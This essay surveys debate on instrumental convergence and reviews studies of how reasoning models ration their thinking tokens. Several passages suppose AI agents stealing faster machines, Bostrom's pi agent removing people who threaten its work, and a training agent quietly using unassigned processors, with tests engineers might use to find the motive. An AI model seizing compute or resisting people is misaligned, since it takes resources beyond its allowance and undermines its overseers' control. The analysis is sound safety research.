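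Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports the thesis in its frightening form. Taking the faster machine raises the agent's chance of winning the bet from 98.1% to 99.99%, so on the first account it promotes the goal. If the conjecture came in an unbreakable code, taking the machine wouldn't raise that chance, so it wouldn't promote the goal. The account therefore supports taking compute for some goals and not for others, which is less than Bostrom's thesis needs.

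Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney says the claim may not help us predict much, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Compute is easier to rank than power in general, since a machine can do everything that a slower machine of the same kind can do, and more. But when the agent must choose between compute and something else, such as the trust of the people who run it, which option gives it more power may again depend on what it wants. Tarsney also thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the case that most worries Bostrom.

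David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) criticizes attempts to prove such claims mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede part of this criticism about their own model. They say it shows what a powerful agent would do if it could find a way, but is not suited to working out when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

### A bet, a proof and an endless list

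Given these objections, the outcome depends heavily on the goal. To compare goals, suppose each agent can try to steal a machine that uses a hundredth as many units for the same computing, and ends up with nothing if the theft fails. The agents that want a proof have a credence of 0.5 that one exists and get 100 units for finding it. They differ in how likely each attempt is to succeed if a proof exists. An attempt, like a check, uses 2 units on the old machine and 0.02 on the new one. The last agent has a fixed computing budget and gets the same reward for every conjecture it settles.

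| Goal | Value without the machine | Value with it | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the bet | 91.4 | 99.8 | 8.4% |
| Find a proof, each attempt has a 50% chance | 41.5 | 49.8 | 17% |
| Find a proof, each attempt has a 1% chance | 0 | 44.1 | Any risk below 100% |
| Settle as many conjectures as possible | Any amount | 100 times as much | 99% |

The agent looking for the harder proof most resembles the machine in the Riemann story. Its first attempt has a 0.5% chance of success overall, so it is worth 0.5 units but costs 2, and on its present machine the agent gives up at once. With the faster machine, it would make up to 388 attempts and expect 44.1 units. It loses nothing by trying to steal the faster machine, since failure would leave it where it already is. An agent whose goal is out of reach may therefore be more dangerous than one that can nearly reach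 its goal, even if both goals have the same limited value.

But the hard proof does not make the agent want computing power without limit. Even with unlimited free compute, its plan would be worth at most 50 units, because there may be no proof to find. After getting the first machine, it would accept a risk of at most about 12% to get that compute. Once it has a proof, its only reason to continue is any remaining doubt about errors.

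Whether it has one machine or a billion, the agent with the endless list will accept almost a 50% risk of losing everything to double its compute. If it took a 49% risk ten times in a row, it would have about one chance in 800 of keeping anything, even though each gamble raised the number of conjectures it expected to settle. If the conjectures get harder, so that doubling its compute lets it settle only twenty-one instead of twenty, it should accept a risk of no more than about 5%.

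Unbounded evaluation therefore doesn't make an agent want unlimited compute. The agent in the bet may never find out whether it was right, yet one good machine gives it nearly everything it wants. An agent that earns 1 unit for every pair of numbers it multiplies can check each answer in a fixed number of steps, but it always has a use for another machine. Bostrom's agent that calculates the digits of pi is like this second agent, and he expects it to seek unlimited resources and, if it can, to remove anyone who threatens its work.

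## Do present AI systems ration their thinking, and do they seek more compute?

The agents in earlier sections either calculate what another step of thinking is worth or follow a rule derived from such a calculation. Nobody programs language models to do either, so experiments are needed to find out whether they ration their thinking anyway or can learn to.

### How a language model thinks

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. A *reasoning model* first writes out its working, which may run to thousands of tokens, then a marker that ends the thinking, and then its answer. The working is part of the text so far, so it can change which answer is most probable. Each token of working is therefore a computation, and writing the end marker is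 the metalevel decision to stop.

Companies sell this thinking by the token and let customers adjust the amount. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that customers can set the effort of OpenAI's reasoning models from none to a maximum, and that they pay for the reasoning as well as the answer. Anthropic's Claude models have a similar setting. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a set of programming tasks while using 76% fewer output tokens. The setting resembles the price of a check in the bet, because the customer chooses it and the model must still work out how much thinking each question deserves.

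### Charging a model for its tokens

An early attempt to teach models this came from De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, who turned Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a piece of working z is

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × (length of z).

P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer from the question alone, P(y | z, x) is the probability from the question and the reasoning together, and γ is the penalty per token. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Reasoning that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 gains only about 0.12, so it is worth writing only if it is very short.

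Unlike Russell and Wefald's formula, this reward can favour some thinking that makes a model surer of an answer it was already going to give. If the conjecture in the bet is true, a clean check raises the agent's credence from 0.7 to 0.824, and the reward for that check would be 0.16 before the length penalty. The original formula would give the check no value, since the agent bets "true" in any case.

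De Sabbata and colleagues used two small models from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. Each model wrote four pieces of working for each question. The researchers kept the working that earned an above-average reward, trained the model further on it, and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared this method with STaR, an earlier one that keeps any working that leads to a correct answer, however long it is.

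| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Tokens, 3B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Tokens, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Reward with a price per token | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut the number of tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR. The gains in accuracy are within the margins of error, so the safest reading is that accuracy did not fall.

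A model that saves tokens by thinking less about everything is not rationing its thinking. To test for rationing, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it without any working. With their training method, the smaller model wrote 50% less on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% less under STaR, so it had learned to tell them apart. The larger model wrote 36% less on easy questions under both methods, so it had learned to be brief but was no more selective than under STaR.

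### Stopping once the answer is there

Without such training, models often keep thinking after they have reached the answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, give the example of a maths problem where the correct answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote another 452 before it stopped. They found such unnecessary steps in more than half of the samples from each of three models.

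Some of those steps may have been worthwhile. When a model first reaches an answer, the answer could still be wrong, so checking it is reasonable for the same reason that the bettor runs a second check after a clean first one. Huang and colleagues' measure covers only responses that ended correctly, where later checking always looks wasted.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence that the extra length is unnecessary. They had a model develop four pieces of working at once instead of one, and keep those to which it gave the highest average probability per token. On 100 maths problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, while the average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. The search takes roughly three times as many tokens in total as ordinary writing, because the model develops four pieces of working. Huang and colleagues therefore also train models on the short working that such a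 search finds, so that the models can produce it in a single attempt.

In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) use a separate program to stop a model's thinking. Reasoning models tend to write words such as "wait" or "alternatively" when they begin to doubt or recheck an answer. At these points, the program shows the model its working so far and prompts it to score, out of 100, whether this is enough to answer the question. The program ends the thinking only if the score is very high. For three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, this shortened the thinking by 29% to 35%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

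Asking for a score also takes time, so the best interval between questions balances the time spent deciding whether to stop against the time lost by stopping late. Total running time rose when the program could ask more often than every 64 tokens, because of the extra questions. It also rose when the program asked less often, because the model ran past good places to stop.

Hammar and colleagues believe they were the first to apply the theory of optimal stopping to models that revise their own work. They could use test scores, an easier signal than the model's opinion of its own reasoning, which Xiang and colleagues' program relies on. Hammar and colleagues' analysis also fixes a last round in advance, so the system could not revise forever even if revisions carried no penalty.

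### Choosing how hard to think before starting

A model can also decide how much to think when it first sees the question. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response by choosing hardly any thinking, brief thinking or long thinking. The reward for a correct answer is 1.3 in the first mode, 1.2 in the second and 1.0 in the third, but in the first two it shrinks with every token. The first mode therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, the second for those of 800 to 3,000, and the third for anything longer.

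On 500 maths problems, the average response shortened by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On easier school arithmetic, which the model had not trained on, responses were 76% shorter. An earlier version with two modes had failed on a number puzzle. The puzzle's problems are all about equally hard, so the model had no differences to learn from and ended up using one mode for all of them.

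A single token sets the mode, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only that token. They compare how often the model answers a question correctly with and without long working, then train it to favour the more accurate mode, with a slight preference for the short one. By their estimate, this takes about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods.

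Fixing the mode at the start has the same drawback as buying all the bettor's checks in advance, because the choice can't take account of anything learned while working on the problem.

### One budget for a whole exam

These methods treat each question separately, but an agent with limited compute must also decide how to divide it among questions. To test whether reasoning models can do this, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave them exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition maths problems. The prompt gave each question's point value and one token budget for the whole exam, and the aim was to score as many points as possible. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some, or come back to them later. When it ran out of tokens, a separate prompt asked for its answers.

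Fan and colleagues ran 50 exams of each length on seven models. Five were models anyone can download and run: three sizes of Qwen3 and two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. The researchers counted a question as attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it.

They measured how closely the effort on a question followed its position in the exam, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, −1 means that one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

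| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam questions in order and ran short of tokens before the end. The five downloadable models attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted only 23% in the longest exams.

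If every question is worth the same and the model can't tell which are easy, working from the top is as good as any other order. The results on point values are stronger evidence of bad rationing, because the prompt stated the points. If two questions look equally hard but one is worth 2 points and the other 12, a model that can answer only one should choose the 12-point question, wherever it appears. The models hardly responded to the difference in points.

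Fan and colleagues also tested this by giving the easiest questions the most points. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro did well when these questions came first. When the order was reversed, both models still tended to start at the top, with hard questions worth few points, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

To judge which questions were the best use of tokens, Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question on its own, with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens. They ranked the questions by points per token used, counting a question as zero if the model got it wrong. In exams of ten questions, the models' selections matched this ranking no better than chance. About 32% of their tokens went on questions they had failed even with the large budget. The ranking is a demanding standard, because one failure doesn't prove that a question was out of reach, and the models had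 to choose without having tried the questions first. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time among problems can be very hard, but that doesn't excuse the models' choices here, because they could have scored more by simply favouring questions with more points.

When told to plan their budget, the downloadable models attempted 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. They spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it towards the questions with more points. In exams of 20 questions, all seven models did worse with a shared budget than when each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the budget, by 5 percentage points on average. In exams of five, four of the seven did better with the shared budget. The models also tended to work in order in a smaller test that asked them to predict the output of short programs.

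### Estimating the gain and paying the price

To ration its thinking well, an agent must estimate what more thinking would gain and then compare that gain with the price. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. Its learner predicts a series of labels using a simple kind of rule. When some predictions fail, the learner may do better by also considering a richer kind of rule, which needs more computation. It should pay for that computation if the gain per round, multiplied by the number of rounds left, exceeds the price plus the value of the best alternative. With a gain of 0.2 per round, 30 rounds left and no alternative of any value, it should pay up to 6.

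Small neural networks that Li and colleagues trained on this task learned from the payoffs alone to pay at about the right times. Off-the-shelf language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. When they saw only the past labels, they made the same decision whatever the labels were, although their predictions had already started to shift towards the richer rule. When the prompt stated the gain, the models that answered without reasoning first reacted to it but largely ignored the price. Three models that reasoned at length weighed the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in about the right proportions. When given only the labels, just one of these three finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain.

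The exam results partly fit this account. The models in Fan and colleagues' study had to estimate how many tokens each question would need, but they were told how many points each was worth, and even that information had little effect.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) draw a more favourable conclusion, inferring that models learn to economise on computation even when training doesn't penalise them for using more. They asked DeepSeek and Qwen3 models which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models tended to test one pair after another when there were few variables, and more often used each observation to rule out several pairs at once when there were many. This change was smaller or absent for functions where an observation rules out few pairs.

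Their evidence concerns the choice of method, which is one part of metareasoning. The experiment didn't charge for tokens, so it doesn't show that the models would stop sooner if tokens became more expensive. A model could also have learned to use elimination for larger problems from examples of people doing so in its training text. The two findings are compatible, since a model may choose a sensible method for one question and still divide a budget badly among twenty questions.

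### A separate program to decide what to do next

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2026) try to improve control in more capable models without further training. They split an agent into workers, which do the task, and a controller, which decides what the workers should do. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes several next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use given the remaining budget, and then sends instructions to the workers or stops. The controller is prompted to make this judgement and doesn't calculate a value of computation.

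Every call to the model counts against one budget, whether it comes from the controller or a worker, as the standard of bounded optimality requires. For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built an agent with the same workers and the same budget that chooses each step in a single call, with the full history in front of it. The table shows how many percentage points the separate controller added:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
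|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of olympiad-style problems | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Abstract visual puzzles | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Long chains of reasoning | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Rebuilding a program from its documentation | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

All twelve differences favour the controller at the largest budgets (1,200 calls for rebuilding programs and 100 for the other tasks), although several are small. With only 400 calls for rebuilding programs, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. The controller's deliberation used up calls that the workers needed, and only a larger budget made up for this.

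### How far do these results reach?

Dahal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but newer ones have since appeared, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Fan and colleagues tested no models from these companies. The results of both studies may not carry over to the newer models, since a developer could train a model directly on shared budgets, much as Kassenaar and colleagues trained theirs to choose a mode.

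*The Endless Exam* (2026), a set of problems in constructing mathematical objects, gives token counts for the newer models. Over 69 evaluations at high effort, Astra wrote about 445,000 output tokens and Opus 5.5 wrote at least 1.7 million. So two models at settings with the same name can differ nearly fourfold in how much they write. The counts don't show which model rationed its thinking better, because that depends on how much further tokens would have improved the answers.

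### Do agents seek more compute?

Agents in Dahal and colleagues' tests had a budget of calls and gained nothing by leaving any unused, so they should have continued as long as another call had any expected benefit. Without the separate controller, GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls when rebuilding programs, and its score stayed near 64% however large the budget was. With the controller, it kept working and reached 71.5%. The simpler agent therefore used too little of its compute, at least as its designers had set it up.

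With the controller, the agents used between 89% and 101% of the budget on this task. Usage could exceed 100% because the program checked the budget only between cycles and allowed running workers to finish. Someone who saw only the totals might think the agents had chosen to make extra calls.

None of these experiments gave a model the chance to take compute that belonged to someone else, so they can't show whether it would. An agent could start doing so while it is learning to use tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes a typical training setup. One program runs the training, another runs the agent's working environments in sandboxes, which are enclosed workspaces meant to keep its actions away from other machines, and a third passes information between the model and the environment. If the reward in such a system depends only on completing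 the task, the agent loses no reward by using more computation, as in the bet with free checks. De Sabbata and colleagues note that their method would need to penalise agents for using tools as well as tokens.

Suppose engineers found an agent in such a system using processors nobody had assigned to it. The extra compute might have helped with its task, which they could test by giving the agent plenty of compute and seeing whether the behaviour stopped. Or training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, for example because the scoring program gave credit for any processor in use. In that case, the behaviour should be rarer in copies of the model from before the training. If neither test gave a clear result, the motive would remain unknown. The agent's written reasoning might not settle the question, since De Sabbata and colleagues cite studies that cast doubt on whether models rely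 on such reasoning to reach their answers.

Even if an agent clearly took compute for its task, that would not show that its goal was unbounded. The bettor and the agent that wants to settle as many conjectures as possible might both steal one faster machine, but only the second would go on taking large risks to get more compute. To tell which kind of agent they have, engineers would have to observe it when more compute could add almost nothing to its task.
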